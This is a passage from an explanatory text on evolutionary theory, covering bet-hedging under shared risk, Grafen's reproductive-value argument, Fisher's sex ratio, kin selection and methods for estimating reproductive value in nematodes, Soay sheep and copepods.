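With ten places, all of them have a bad year together only about once in 1,000 years, so a tiny resting fraction is enough protection. Dispersal and hedging can therefore partly replace each other. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (2026) likewise accounts for space by including migration rates, along with births and deaths, in the growth rate of a type that lives across varied places.

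Frank summarises such cases with the correlation $\rho$ between the success of two randomly chosen carriers of a rule. If success varies only a little around an average close to one, the rule's long-run growth is roughly $\mu - \rho\sigma^2/2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of a carrier's success. When risk is fully shared, $\rho = 1$ and growth is roughly $\mu - \sigma^2/2$. When risk is independent and the population is large, $\rho$ is almost zero and only the mean matters.

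Frank also warns that the slogan "natural selection maximises geometric mean fitness" misleads as often as it helps. Competition makes each type's success depend on how common that type is. If animals compete separately in many places, two types can coexist even though one has the higher geometric mean fitness.

In simulations from *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* (2026), when conditions fluctuated very fast or only slightly, the best population consisted of individuals that all matched the average conditions. Slower fluctuations favoured individuals whose behaviour drifted during their lives, and bet-hedging helped only when the fluctuations were slower still.

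### Small populations

Long-run growth describes a population too large to die out by chance. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. In one set of runs, they held geometric mean growth at 0.95, so that every population would eventually die out, and varied how much growth differed between years. More variable populations were more likely to survive for 100 generations, because a run of good years could delay extinction. In another set, individuals divided their offspring between a rich but risky habitat and a safe, poorer one. Using both habitats was best for survival, but the best division depended on the number of generations over which survival was measured.

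In those runs, everyone in a population followed the same rule, so the runs do not show which rule would win if several competed. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026) simulated such competition in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*. Each individual inherited a probability of producing fast-growing offspring, which died quickly in harsh conditions, rather than slow-growing, hardy ones. Growth was highest when about 80 per cent of offspring were the fast form, and extinction was least likely when almost none were. Populations limited to 100 individuals evolved a probability between these two. As the researchers raised the limit, the evolved probability approached the one that gave the highest growth. The larvae's 25 per cent therefore applies to a large population, and a small one might evolve to commit less.

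### Dividing by the population's growth

Grafen (1999) argued in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* that the individual animal's goal is still to maximise its expected reproductive value, even though maximising the long-run growth of a lineage seems to leave it no goal. He reasoned that the shares of everyone alive in the future gene pool must add up to the same total every year. One offspring in a population of ten has a tenth of that total, whereas 1,000 offspring in a population of a million together have only a thousandth. So an animal's offspring should count relative to how many the rest of the population produces in the same year.

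In the example, when a quarter of larvae commit, the population multiplies by 1.5 in good years and 0.75 in bad ones. Relative to this population growth, a committed larva leaves 3/1.5 = 2 descendants in a good year and none in a bad one, an average of 1. A resting larva leaves 1/1.5 = 0.67 in a good year and 1/0.75 = 1.33 in a bad one, which also averages 1. At any other mix, one action has a higher average than the other.

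| Fraction of the population that commits | Expected relative value of committing | Expected relative value of resting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

The general condition comes from a theorem that McNamara published in 1995. Let $r_P(s)$ be the average number of descendants left by carriers of rule $P$ in a year of type $s$, and $f(s)$ the probability of such a year. An established rule $P^*$ is best if, for every alternative $P$,

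$$\sum_s f(s)\,\frac{r_P(s)}{r_{P^*}(s)} \le 1.$$

Grafen recognised this sum as expected reproductive value. To see why maximising it leads to the highest long-run growth, suppose carriers of $P^*$ follow $P$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$. In a year of type $s$, the logarithm of their growth changes by about $\varepsilon\,(r_P/r_{P^*} - 1)$. If the sum is above 1, the average of these changes is positive, so following $P$ occasionally would speed up long-run growth and $P^*$ is not the best rule. If the sum is at most 1, $P$ cannot grow faster than $P^*$ in the long run, because the average logarithm of a ratio is never more than the logarithm of its average.

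The argument only works if mutations can produce every mixture of two rules. Grafen concedes that this is untrue, though often a reasonable working assumption. In a population where all larvae rest, committing has an expected relative value of 1.5, but a mutant that always commits dies out in the first bad year. A mutant that commits with probability 0.1 spreads, because it grows by a factor of 1.04 a year. If only all-or-nothing rules could arise, resting would persist despite the apparent advantage of committing.

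The same mutant shows a limit of a later extension of Grafen's result. Crewe and colleagues, whose theorem relates selection to each animal's expected score relative to its class, suggested reanalysing models of bet-hedging in these terms. But their theorem is exact for a single year in which genes affect behaviour, after which all animals behave alike. The always-committing mutant's expected frequency rises by half in one year while it is rare, but the mutant is still certain to disappear eventually.

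### Whether an individual hedges

Grafen concluded that bet-hedging is an unhelpful idea when we think of individuals as making decisions. His example is a species whose generations are wet or dry with equal probability. Each parent divides its effort between offspring that survive only wet conditions and offspring that survive only dry ones, and the best division is half and half. Suppose instead that each parent tosses a coin and puts all its effort into one kind. About half of the parents then leave no survivors in each generation, so an individual's success varies far more. But in a very large population the total number of survivors is the same, so the two rules do equally well. The variation that matters is in the combined success of everyone with the same genes.

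He also rejected the view that some members of a hedging brood sacrifice themselves for the others. A resting larva seems worse off in absolute numbers, with 1 expected descendant against 1.5 for a committed one. But its single descendant in a bad year is a larger share of a smaller population, which exactly offsets the difference.

This explains convincingly what each larva gains, but less well why a quarter of them commit. When both actions have a relative value of 1, a single larva does equally well with either, so its own prospects don't favour a probability of 0.25 over any other. Selection maintains that proportion in the population because whichever action becomes too common loses value. Modellers can use geometric mean fitness to find the right mixture directly, and relative value to show that no animal could gain by departing from it.

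### Which models backward induction can solve

McNamara, Webb and Collins (1995) wrote that individual optimisation fails in fluctuating environments and that dynamic programming alone cannot find the best rule. They considered a year with two parts, one with the same conditions every year and the other with unpredictable conditions. Grafen's result does not remove the difficulty. To work backwards, one needs the value of each state at the end of the constant part. That value depends on how many other animals will survive each kind of weather, which in turn depends on the rule one is trying to find.

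McNamara later sorted models of an animal's behaviour over a season by the types of risk they include, and identified those that dynamic programming can solve by itself. The larvae illustrate the boundary between these models and those that dynamic programming cannot solve alone.

| Risk still to come when the animals choose | What the best rule maximises | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent only | Expected number of descendants | Ordinary backward induction |
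| Independent only, after shared conditions that all can observe | Expected number, given those conditions | Ordinary backward induction for each kind of year |
| Shared and unpredictable | Long-run growth, or expected relative value | Backward induction combined with a search for the population's growth in each kind of year |

Shared conditions cause no problem in the middle row because, once the kind of year is known, having more descendants is always better. If larvae knew in advance whether a year would be good or bad, they would all commit in good years and all rest in bad ones, and the lineage would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, a year.

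When shared risk is unpredictable, a modeller can guess the population's growth in each kind of year, divide each action's value in that year by that growth, and find the best action. Repeating these steps never settles on an answer for the larvae, because committing is better if none of them commit and resting is better if all of them do. The modeller has to change the fraction that commits a little at a time until the two actions have equal value.

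### What a cue adds to growth

For a single choice under independent risk, a cue is worth how much it raises average reproductive value. Under shared risk, Bergstrom and Lachmann measure its worth by how much it raises the logarithm of long-run growth. Their simplest model has two kinds of year and two forms, and each form survives only one kind of year. Without a cue, the fastest-growing lineage produces each form in proportion to how often the kind of year it survives occurs. If both kinds are equally likely, half the lineage dies every year, so a perfect cue doubles its growth however many offspring the survivors have. In this model, the worth of any cue equals the mutual information between the cue and the year.

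When the wrong form can survive, the cue's worth still equals the mutual information in some cases, including the larvae's, as long as the best lineage hedges after every cue. Otherwise its worth is lower. The table shows this for larvae that all receive the same cue.

| Accuracy of the cue | Commit after a "good" cue | Commit after a "bad" cue | Long-run growth | Gain from the cue | Limit set by mutual information |
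|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 10% | 1.08 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 0 | 1.26 | 18.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.73 | 63% | 100% |

Under independent risk, the 60 per cent cue would not help. Committing would be worth 1.8 after a "good" cue and 1.2 after a "bad" one, so larvae should commit either way. Under shared risk, the same weak cue helps because the lineage can adjust its mixture in response. But a plant loses no growth by treating two signals as one if the best response to both is the same, as Cohen showed in a 1967 sequel to his seed model.

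The limit in the last column holds only if everyone perceives the same thing. Rivoire and Leibler (2011), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, showed that a population can exceed it if individuals make separate errors. Suppose each larva judges the year correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and commits if it perceives a good year. Then 80 per cent commit in good years and 20 per cent in bad ones, and the lineage grows by factors of 2.6 and 0.8. No larva is better informed than under the shared 80 per cent cue, but the lineage's long-run growth is 1.44, a gain of 36 per cent, because the separate errors spread the risk.

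### Age as a cue

An animal or seed may also carry information about shared conditions without sensing them. Law and Xue extended Cohen's model by letting the chance of germination depend on a seed's age. In their simulations, good and bad years each came in runs of random length, averaging about five years. Plants produce new seeds only in good years, and the chance that another good year follows is 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for years in general. A seed's age therefore helps predict whether the next year will be good.

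Under the best rule, dormant seeds rarely germinated at first and became more likely to germinate as their age approached the usual length of a run of bad years. The population grew faster when seeds could distinguish more ages, but the benefit levelled off beyond that length. If each year was independent of the last, age carried no information, so the best germination fraction was the same at every age. Age also raised growth more than a shared external cue with the same mutual information did. One likely reason is that seeds of different ages can respond differently in the same year, much as larvae do when they make separate errors.

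Field data are too limited to test this. Between the first and second years, germination rises in some plants and falls in others, and few studies continue past the second year. There is better evidence that organisms can keep time as the model requires. Law and Xue cite an experiment on the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* in constant conditions. Its cells stayed in clumps for 7.6 generations on average, with little variation, but swam freely for random periods that averaged 81 generations.

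### Whether nematodes hedge

Avery considered the assumption of independent risk a real defect of his nematode model, in which all larvae with the same information follow the same thresholds and so take the same form. He thought worms probably share most of their risks over short periods, before they disperse, and fewer over longer ones. A lineage that soon spreads over many apples has little need to hedge, as the table of places showed for the larvae.

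He still thought real worms probably hedge. The crowding pheromone makes larvae become dauers, but researchers have never made all of them do so in standard tests. Some larvae don't become dauers even at 1,000 times the concentration that turns more than a tenth of them into dauers. In good conditions, by contrast, every larva can develop towards reproduction.

Avery inferred that becoming a dauer may be the dangerous choice in nature, which he found counterintuitive. In the cue table, the best lineage stops committing altogether after a fairly reliable "bad" cue, but it keeps some larvae resting unless a "good" cue is perfectly reliable. It can therefore abandon the risky option completely, but not the safe one. Worms can abandon the dauer form but apparently not reproductive growth, so by the same logic reproduction would have to be the safe option. Most dauers do die without finding food,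 but this would favour hedging only if the dauers of one lineage tended to fail together.

The leftover larvae have other possible explanations. Based on Rivoire and Leibler's model, larvae in the same dish may detect different amounts of pheromone, or respond to it differently, without any inherited rule for differing. Food also affects the decision, so larvae with strong pheromone and plenty to eat get conflicting signals. And a mechanism that worked well at natural concentrations might be imperfect at extreme ones, where selection has rarely acted on it.

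A mixture of forms is therefore weak evidence of hedging unless it changes with the risk. A study cited by Law and Xue found such a change in desert annuals, which germinate a smaller fraction of their seeds where conditions vary more. *Empirical Evidence of a Bet‐Hedging Strategy in the Carrot Cyst Nematode* (2025) makes a case for hedging in a nematode that parasitizes carrots. In *C. elegans*, one could test for hedging by comparing strains from steady and unpredictable habitats. If the larvae that resist the pheromone are a hedge, their proportion should be higher in strains whose dauers have more often failed together.

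## When value depends on rivals, mates and relatives

In the last section, committing became less valuable as more larvae did it, although the larvae never met. Other animals can also change the value of a choice directly, by eating the food, winning the mates or carrying the same genes. A modeller then has to know what the rest of the population does before calculating any values. Since other animals also follow an inherited rule, the modeller looks for a rule that is the best one to follow when everyone else follows it.

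Fisher found such a rule when he explained why males and females are about equally common in so many species. According to Grafen (2006), in *A theory of Fisher's reproductive value*, this explanation was the only argument in Fisher's 1930 book that explicitly treated reproductive value as something animals maximise.

### The value of a son

Every animal in a sexual species has one father and one mother, so males and females each supply half the ancestry of all later generations. The sons in a generation therefore have the same total reproductive value as the daughters, however many there are of each. If there are three daughters for every son, the average son has three times the reproductive value of the average daughter.

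Suppose every mother in that population raises one son and three daughters, and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. A son is then worth three daughters, so each brood is worth six daughters. A rare mother who raises four sons has a brood worth twelve, so an inherited tendency to have sons spreads. As sons become more common, each one loses value. Once the sexes are equally common, every brood of four is worth the same, whatever its mix, and the advantage of having sons is gone.

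If a son takes twice the resources to raise as a daughter, raising either sex is equally worthwhile when a son has twice the reproductive value of a daughter, which happens when there are two daughters for every son. In general, selection leads parents as a whole to put equal total resources into each sex.

Fisher counted parental investment only up to the end of care. Deaths after that don't affect the sex ratio he predicted. If half of all independent sons die before breeding, the survivors have twice the reproductive value, so a newly independent son has the same value as before. Deaths during care do matter, because they raise the investment needed for each son reared. If more sons than daughters die during care, sons should be more common at birth but rarer by the end of care. Fisher thought human births fitted this pattern fairly closely.

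Charles Darwin offered an explanation of the sex ratio in the first edition of *The Descent of Man* but withdrew it from the second. Grafen suggests that he may have noticed a gap in it, since nobody yet knew that both parents contribute equally to each offspring.

In some species they don't, and for these Grafen proves a more general result:

$$\frac{\text{value of all females}}{\text{value of all males}} = \frac{\text{fraction of a male's genes from his mother}}{\text{fraction of a female's genes from her father}}.$$

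Male bees have no father, so the females together have twice the reproductive value of the males. A mother bee still does best by following Fisher's rule and investing equally in sons and daughters. If the sexes are equally common, a daughter has twice the reproductive value of a son, but the mother supplies only half of a daughter's genes and all of a son's, so the two are worth the same to her.

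### Rules that no rare alternative can beat

Biologists call a rule evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can spread among animals that follow it. Huttegger and Zollman give two formal conditions for this when animals meet in random pairs in a very large population. First, no alternative may do better than the rule when almost all the animals follow the rule. Second, if an alternative does equally well, the rule must do better than it in encounters with animals that follow the alternative.

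The sex ratio shows why the second condition matters, although mothers do not compete in pairs. When the sexes are equally common, a mother with three daughters and one son does as well as any other. But if a tenth of mothers have such broods and the rest have two of each, there are 210 daughters for every 190 sons, and a son is worth 1.11 daughters. The unequal broods are then worth 4.11 daughters and the equal ones 4.21, so the excess of daughters shrinks again.

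When animals make a series of decisions, finding a stable rule takes both forward and backward calculation. The model in *A mate to die for?* is about the wasp spider *Argiope bruennichi*. A male can mate only twice, and the female may eat him the first time. Whether he should escape early and look for another female depends on how many unmated females the other males have left. The model finds the best rule in four steps:

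1. Choose a starting rule and assume that every male follows it.
2. Work forward through the season to find how many males and females are in each state at each time.
3. With those numbers fixed, work backwards from the end of the season to find the best rule for one rare male.
4. Assume that every male follows this new rule, and repeat from step 2 until the best reply to a rule is the rule itself.

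According to the model, males should give up their chance of a second female mostly for large virgin females, especially late in the season. They should more often leave small females and those that have already mated.

This kind of search may never settle, as with the larvae that shared the same luck. For the sex ratio, it would jump between only sons and only daughters for ever. Modellers therefore usually move only part of the way to the best reply in each round, as in *The emergence of leaders and followers in foraging pairs*:

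$$\pi_n = (1-d)\,\hat b(\pi_{n-1}) + d\,\pi_{n-1}.$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the rule after $n$ rounds, $\hat b$ is the best reply to the previous rule, and $d$ is the weight given to the previous rule. With $d = 0.9$, the proportion of sons rises from 25 per cent to just over 50 in four rounds. It eventually alternates between about 47 and 53 per cent, because the best reply still switches abruptly from all sons to all daughters when the proportion of sons passes 50 per cent.

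*A general technique for computing evolutionarily stable strategies* (McNamara, 1997) solves this problem by letting the animals make mistakes, with harmful mistakes rarer than minor ones. When sons and daughters are almost equally valuable, mothers produce a mixture of both. Their response therefore changes gradually as the population changes, and the search can settle at 50 per cent of each. The spider model includes errors for the same reason.

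Some cycles are real rather than faults of the search. In a population with three types that beat one another as in rock–paper–scissors, no animal could gain by changing type if all three were equally common. *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* points out that an evolving population may still fail to reach this balance. A modeller who finds a stable rule should therefore also check whether a population starting with another rule would evolve towards it.

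### Stable rules and population growth

A stable rule can make a population grow more slowly. Suppose a few males can fertilise all the females. If every mother has three daughters and one son, the number of females triples in each generation, but it only doubles once selection has made the sexes equally common and mothers average two of each. Mothers who had extra sons while males were rarer gained reproductive value, but the shift slowed the population's growth. A review, *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, likewise notes that selection can raise or lower average fitness in the short term.

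Crowding also matters. In the first section's growing population, females that waited until age two to breed had more daughters in a lifetime than ordinary females, but they died out because they had them later. Without crowding, their numbers grow by a factor of only 1.58 a year, compared with 1.62 for ordinary females.

If crowding stops population growth by killing half the newborns, late breeders take over, as they did in the stationary population. If it instead reduces survival by the same proportion in every year of life, late breeders die out, because they have to live through two years of reduced survival before they have any young.

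Selection therefore favours the most lifetime offspring in one case and the fastest growth in uncrowded conditions in the other. Rohr and Loeuille (2022) credit Mylius and Diekmann with first showing, in 1995, that the form of crowding determines which of these evolution maximises. Evolution often maximises neither. Metz, Mylius and Diekmann (2008), in *When does evolution optimize?*, conclude that pure optimisation works only when the feedback between evolution and the environment is particularly simple. *Frequency dependence 3.0* describes realistic models that meet this condition as exceptions.

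An animal's best choice can still be the one that maximises its reproductive value in the population where it lives, but the modeller has to recalculate reproductive values whenever that population changes.

### Weighing the lives of relatives

A gene can also spread by making its carriers help relatives, who may carry copies of it. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that such help is favoured if $Rb > c$. Here $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ is the cost to the animal that helps, and $R$ is their relatedness, which is ½ for full sisters in most species. If the two animals differ in age or condition, one also has to weight the benefit and the cost by reproductive value, as Taylor and Frank (1996), in *How to Make a Kin Selection Model*, explain:

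$$R\,b\,v_{\text{relative}} > c\,v_{\text{helper}}.$$

Suppose an animal calls out when a hawk attacks. The call raises its sister's chance of surviving the attack by 0.10 and lowers its own by 0.15. If both lives count equally, the benefit is ½ × 0.10 = 0.05, which is less than the cost of 0.15, so the animal should keep quiet. But if the sister is an adult worth 4 and the caller is a juvenile worth 1, as in the stationary example, the benefit is ½ × 0.10 × 4 = 0.20 and the cost is still 0.15, so the juvenile should call.

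Survivors should be valued according to the state they will be in. Just after the attack, the caller is still a juvenile. If the same figures applied to survival over a whole year, a surviving caller would be an adult worth 4 by the end of it. Calling would then reduce the juvenile's expected reproductive value by 0.15 × 4 = 0.60, and it should not help.

The value of helping a relative also depends on whether the help increases its survival, its births or both. Taylor and Frank analyse a juvenile that helps its mother at some risk to itself, using a model with the same form as the juvenile and adult example. If the help increases both the mother's survival and her births by 10 per cent, the juvenile should accept a reduction of up to 20 per cent in its own survival. If the help increases only her births, it should accept no more than 10 per cent, because this year's young make up only half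 of an adult's value.

Taylor and Frank assume that everyone else follows the established rule and that the mix of classes is stable. They also assume that the effects of genes add up and that a new gene changes behaviour only slightly. Because the change is slight, the modeller can ignore the extra helpfulness of the helper's own descendants. It alters reproductive values a little, but its effect on the spread of the gene is tiny compared with the direct effect of the help.

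The modeller must also include everyone the act affects, including relatives who lose out in competition. This can change the best sex ratio. Suppose pairs of unrelated mothers share a patch, and their young mate there before the daughters leave. Each mother raises one son and three daughters. Her success is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her son mates with, which is 3 + 3 = 6. If one mother instead raised two sons and two daughters, there would be five females and three males on the patch. Her sons could expect two-thirds of the matings, so her success would be 2 + 3.33 = 5.33.

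The same change would raise her total from 6 to 8 in a population where all the young mix before mating, but on the shared patch it lowers her total, partly because her sons compete with each other. A ratio of three daughters to one son is therefore stable there. With $N$ mothers to a patch, the stable proportion of sons is $(N-1)/2N$, which approaches one half as $N$ increases.

Relatedness can also limit the damage that rivals do to one another. Taylor and Frank consider parasites that share a host. A more competitive parasite gets a larger share of the host's resources, but the total shrinks in proportion to the parasites' average competitiveness. Under the stable rule, the fraction of resources left equals the average relatedness within the group, counting each parasite's relatedness to itself. The parasites therefore leave half of the resources intact when this average is ½ and destroy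 almost all of them when it is close to zero.

### Grafen's proof

In these examples, reproductive value gives the right answer once we know what the population does. Grafen set out to prove that this holds widely, and that selection tends to produce individuals who act as if maximising their reproductive value.

He starts from George Price's 1970 equation, which shows that a gene becomes more common if its carriers tend to leave more offspring. But when animals belong to different classes, a gene's frequency can change without selection, as the average trait did in Lion's simulated beetles. Suppose that in the stationary example every adult and no juvenile carries a gene that has no effect. There are two juveniles for every adult, so a third of the population carries it. A year later, all the juveniles and half the adults carry it, which is 83 per cent of the population. If each adult counts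 as four juveniles, the frequency is two-thirds in both years.

Grafen finds the weights for any set of classes by tracing genes backwards. He takes a copy of a gene in one animal, works out the chance that it came from a parent in each class, and repeats this over many generations. The proportion of distant ancestors in a class is that class's total reproductive value. Dividing this total by the number of animals in the class gives each animal's reproductive value.

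With these weights, a gene spreads if its carriers produce offspring of greater total value than other members of their class do. This leads to a condition for a rule that no rare alternative can beat. For a finite number of classes, it is

$$\sum_j n_j \sum_i v_i\, b_{ij} \;\le\; \sum_j n_j \sum_i v_i\, a_{ij}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of parents in class $j$, and $v_i$ is the value of an offspring in class $i$. A parent in class $j$ has $a_{ij}$ such offspring under the established rule and $b_{ij}$ under the alternative, each weighted by the share of its genes that the parent supplies. The established rule must therefore produce at least as much reproductive value as any possible alternative. The values $v_i$ are the same for all parents, so a modeller can study one choice, such as how heavy to make sons, separately from the others.

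The proof brings together four ways Fisher used the concept of reproductive value. It is the weight of an individual in an average gene frequency, and also the weight of a whole class, such as all males. A parent's reproductive value is the sum of its shares in the values of its offspring. Finally, individuals act as if they were maximising their reproductive value.

Grafen states that the proof assumes an infinite population, generations that do not overlap, and individuals that each stay in one class for life. It also assumes that individuals affect only their own number of offspring, which rules out helping relatives. It leaves out chance and most cases in which success depends on what others do, although it includes the sex ratio. Other work covers some of these gaps separately, including Grafen's 1999 argument about shared risk.

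Grafen notes that one can include ageing by treating a survivor as the offspring of its younger self, but he leaves choices that change an animal's own class for later work. This limit matters most for developmental decisions, because a larva chooses its future class when it chooses its form. McNamara's earlier result is better support for treating reproductive value as the goal of a larva's decisions. In that result, the rule with the highest growth rate maximises reproductive value in every state its carriers reach.

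Grafen's condition also assumes that carriers of a new gene rarely use the new behaviour, so they are spread across the classes like everyone else. If they always use it, they may be spread differently, and one would instead compare the growth rates of the lineages with and without the gene. Grafen concedes that reproductive value has no obvious role in that comparison. The two tests can agree when the new behaviour differs only slightly from the old one.

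### Whether one measure of fitness is enough

In 2004, the philosopher André Ariew and the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that no single measure of fitness works for every kind of population dynamics. Several examples above support them. Lifetime number of offspring predicts the winner if crowding kills newborns, but growth rate does if crowding affects all ages equally. When chance events affect a whole population alike, a lineage's average success can be a poor predictor of its future.

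Grafen only partly answers Ariew and Lewontin. He offers one method that works for many kinds of class and life history, but it gives different values in different populations. A brood of four sons is worth 12 daughters in a population with three daughters per son, but only four where the sexes are equally common. Nobody could work out the brood's value from the mother's own survival and births. Ariew and Lewontin are therefore right if fitness is supposed to be a number an animal has regardless of its population. The method also shows whether a rare gene will begin to spread, but that may not be enough to predict where evolution will end up.

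Population geneticists have a different objection. Grafen writes that they have rejected optimisation principles since P. A. P. Moran's influential 1964 paper, *On the nonexistence of adaptive topographies*. An adaptive topography is an imaginary landscape in which height represents a population's average fitness and selection always leads uphill. Grafen's claim is about what individuals act as if they were maximising, so it can be true even if no such landscape exists. In the sex-ratio example, selection favoured mothers with more valuable broods while the population's growth per generation fell from threefold to twofold.

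This reply does not settle whether genes allow the best rule to evolve. Suppose only animals with two different versions of a gene follow the best rule. When two of them mate, on average half of their offspring inherit two copies of the same version and follow a worse rule. Even strong selection can therefore never produce a population in which every animal follows the best rule.

Grafen defends leaving out such details because biologists seldom know them and they differ between species, whereas an argument like Fisher's applies, at least tentatively, to a great many species. That is a good reason to begin with reproductive value when the genetics are unknown. When researchers know which genes affect a decision, they can use a full genetic model to check whether the best rule could become established.

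## Measuring reproductive value and testing the rule

The calculations so far took survival and birth rates as given, but researchers studying real animals have to measure them. A life table needs only births and deaths by age. A state-based model also needs the chances of moving from one state to another, and states such as food reserves are hard to observe in the wild. Researchers who have a pedigree, a record of each animal's parents, can try to estimate reproductive value without a life table or a state-based model. They take all the animals of one kind that were alive in some past year and calculate the average number of descendants they have left. This method follows Fisher's definition directly.

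### Counting descendants

*The estimation of reproductive values from pedigrees* tests this shortcut on simulated animals, whose true reproductive values the researchers could calculate. They simulated four life histories at least 100 times each, with about 1,000 animals in each population. At the start, every animal received a unique marker that it passed on to its offspring, so the researchers could later count its descendants.

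In one example population, a quarter of one-year-olds survive to age two, and a quarter of two-year-olds survive to age three. Two-year-olds have two surviving offspring on average, and three-year-olds have eight. The population is stationary, and in reproductive value a two-year-old is worth four one-year-olds and a three-year-old is worth eight. Projecting the matrix forward gives the values one would estimate from a pedigree, on average, after different numbers of years.

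| Years of pedigree | Apparent value of a two-year-old | Apparent value of a three-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 5.8 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| True value | 4 | 8 |

After one year, a three-year-old appears to be worth 32 one-year-olds because it has just left eight young, while three-quarters of the one-year-olds have died. A year later, most of those young have died too. The estimates take about ten years to settle.

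By then, chance is the bigger problem. Even averages over hundreds of animals with identical prospects differed considerably between populations. In a life history with juveniles, helpers and breeders, many estimates were two or three times the true value. In the example above, a population of 1,000 has only about 48 three-year-olds. Given the variation in survival and births, the estimate of their value should have a standard deviation of about a third of the true value after ten years and nearly half after 20.

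No depth of pedigree therefore works well for a population of this size, because the estimates are biased with fewer than about ten time steps and imprecise with more. Their spread shrinks with the square root of population size, so reducing it to a tenth of the true value after ten years would take about 11,000 animals, all with known parents.

The researchers also estimated survival and birth rates from the same simulated records and used those rates to calculate reproductive values. One year of records was enough for an accurate answer, and the typical error for three-year-olds would be about 5 per cent. Chance affects this estimate in only one year, whereas its effects build up over every generation of a pedigree.

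This comparison favours the model because the researchers knew which states mattered. A pedigree might reveal a difference that a model leaves out. To test this, they simulated bold and shy animals, with bold one-year-olds having 1.8 times the reproductive value of shy ones. They did not see the difference when they followed 25 animals of each kind and age, although that is a small sample.

They also let reproductive effort evolve in animals whose chance of reaching age two fell as they bred more at age one. The true reproductive values predicted an optimal effort of 0.5. Populations that started with an effort of 0 and of 1 both evolved close to that optimum, even though the pedigree estimates from different populations varied by orders of magnitude. Selection depended on the animals' average prospects, which a single population's pedigree measured poorly.

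### Pedigrees of wild sheep

Hunter, Pemberton and colleagues (2019) were more hopeful in *Pedigree-based estimation of reproductive value*. They studied Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda, using records from 1985 to 2015. To count only descent from the animals of interest, they removed the links between those animals and their parents. A living animal then counted as one copy of its own genes, each of its offspring as half a copy, and so on. Individual contributions settled fairly quickly. The correlation between contributions five years after birth and those in 2015 was often as high as 0.8.

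However, a contribution can settle and still reflect luck, as when a ram survives a bad winter by chance and leaves many young. The simulation study also gives a less favourable account of the sheep data, describing the individual estimates as unstable and noting that they varied greatly between groups born in different years. Some of that variation may be real, since Hunter and colleagues found that survival over the first winter largely determined a group's later contribution.

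Missing parents also make reproductive value harder to measure. About nine immigrant males a year entered the study population, and immigrant males sired around a fifth of the lambs. By 2015, researchers could trace only 7.8 per cent of the population's genes to males alive in 1985 and 20.6 per cent to females alive that year. With a complete pedigree and no immigration, each figure would be 50 per cent. Hunter and colleagues therefore divided each contribution by the total they could trace to all animals alive at the same time. This makes the shares comparable but cannot recover the descendants missing from the pedigree.

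### An egg whose value changes with the date

Many small animals have no recorded pedigree. *Early is better* (Varpe, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2007) instead used a state-based model, built from field and laboratory data, to calculate the value of eggs laid by the copepod *Calanoides acutus*. This small crustacean feeds on phytoplankton in the Southern Ocean and spends the winter dormant in deep water, where there is no food but few predators.

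The model describes older copepods by their developmental stage, body size, energy reserves and depth. It uses dynamic programming to find when they should move between the surface and the deep, how to divide food between growth and storage, and when to use their reserves.

When food appeared early in the year, eggs laid about a month before the phytoplankton bloom had the highest reproductive value. The young could develop while predators were less dangerous, and they had time to reach a stage that can survive the winter. Eggs laid in the second half of the feeding season had almost no reproductive value, even though food was still plentiful.

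Most mothers nevertheless laid after the peak in egg value. Before the bloom, a mother can make eggs only from stored energy, but once she is feeding she can make many more. Fifty eggs worth 0.3 each have a higher total value than ten worth 1 each. Varpe and colleagues compared three feeding seasons.

| Feeding season | Share of next year's eggs that came from the earliest 10% of eggs | Average value of an early egg relative to a later one |
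|---|---|---|
| Early | 31% | 5.3 |
| Intermediate | 18% | 2.3 |
| Late | 13% | 1.5 |

The last column is higher than the egg counts alone would suggest, because early eggs grow into females that themselves lay early.

Testing the model would require following eggs laid on different dates until the survivors bred. Egg counts and food measurements alone could mislead, because most eggs would appear when food was plentiful, and a biologist might conclude that this was the best time to hatch. To follow the eggs, Varpe and colleagues suggest moving the research ship with the current instead of along a fixed route, or working in fjords and large enclosures. Until someone runs such a test, the seasonal values are predictions. They also depend on the assumption that every year is the same, although satellite data showed that the food supply varied.

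### A parameter that assumes the answer

A modeller can also measure a quantity in a way that assumes the conclusion being tested. Avery's nematode model depends on the worms' failure rate per hour of development, which he estimated from laboratory data in three ways.

One method assumes that a larva's reproductive value is proportional to its size. Larvae grow at a rate of 0.064 per hour, so their reproductive value is estimated to increase at the same rate.

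Another estimate of the failure rate uses the equation for population growth. A laboratory worm lays its first egg 64.4 hours after fertilisation, then lays 5.3 eggs an hour until its sperm run out after 327 eggs. Discounting these eggs at 0.068 per hour makes their total value equal to one egg. In the laboratory, where few worms die young, the population grows at this rate. In a stationary population, the same exponential discount represents deaths, so 0.068 per hour is the failure rate at which worms with this laying schedule would just replace themselves. Wild worms with little food probably lay fewer eggs, so their failure rate may be lower.

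To allow for this, Avery used the number of sperm. These worms make their sperm before their eggs, so each extra sperm allows one more offspring but delays all the others. A mutant with 499 offspring starts laying 2.6 hours late, which implies a delay of about 54 seconds per sperm. These figures put the best number of sperm at roughly 13.8 divided by the failure rate. A failure rate of 0.068 gives just over 200 sperm, but real worms make 327. Avery assumed that 327 is the best number in nature and solved for the failure rate, which gave his preferred figure of 0.042. Using another laboratory's measurement of how fast worms make sperm, he got 0.027.

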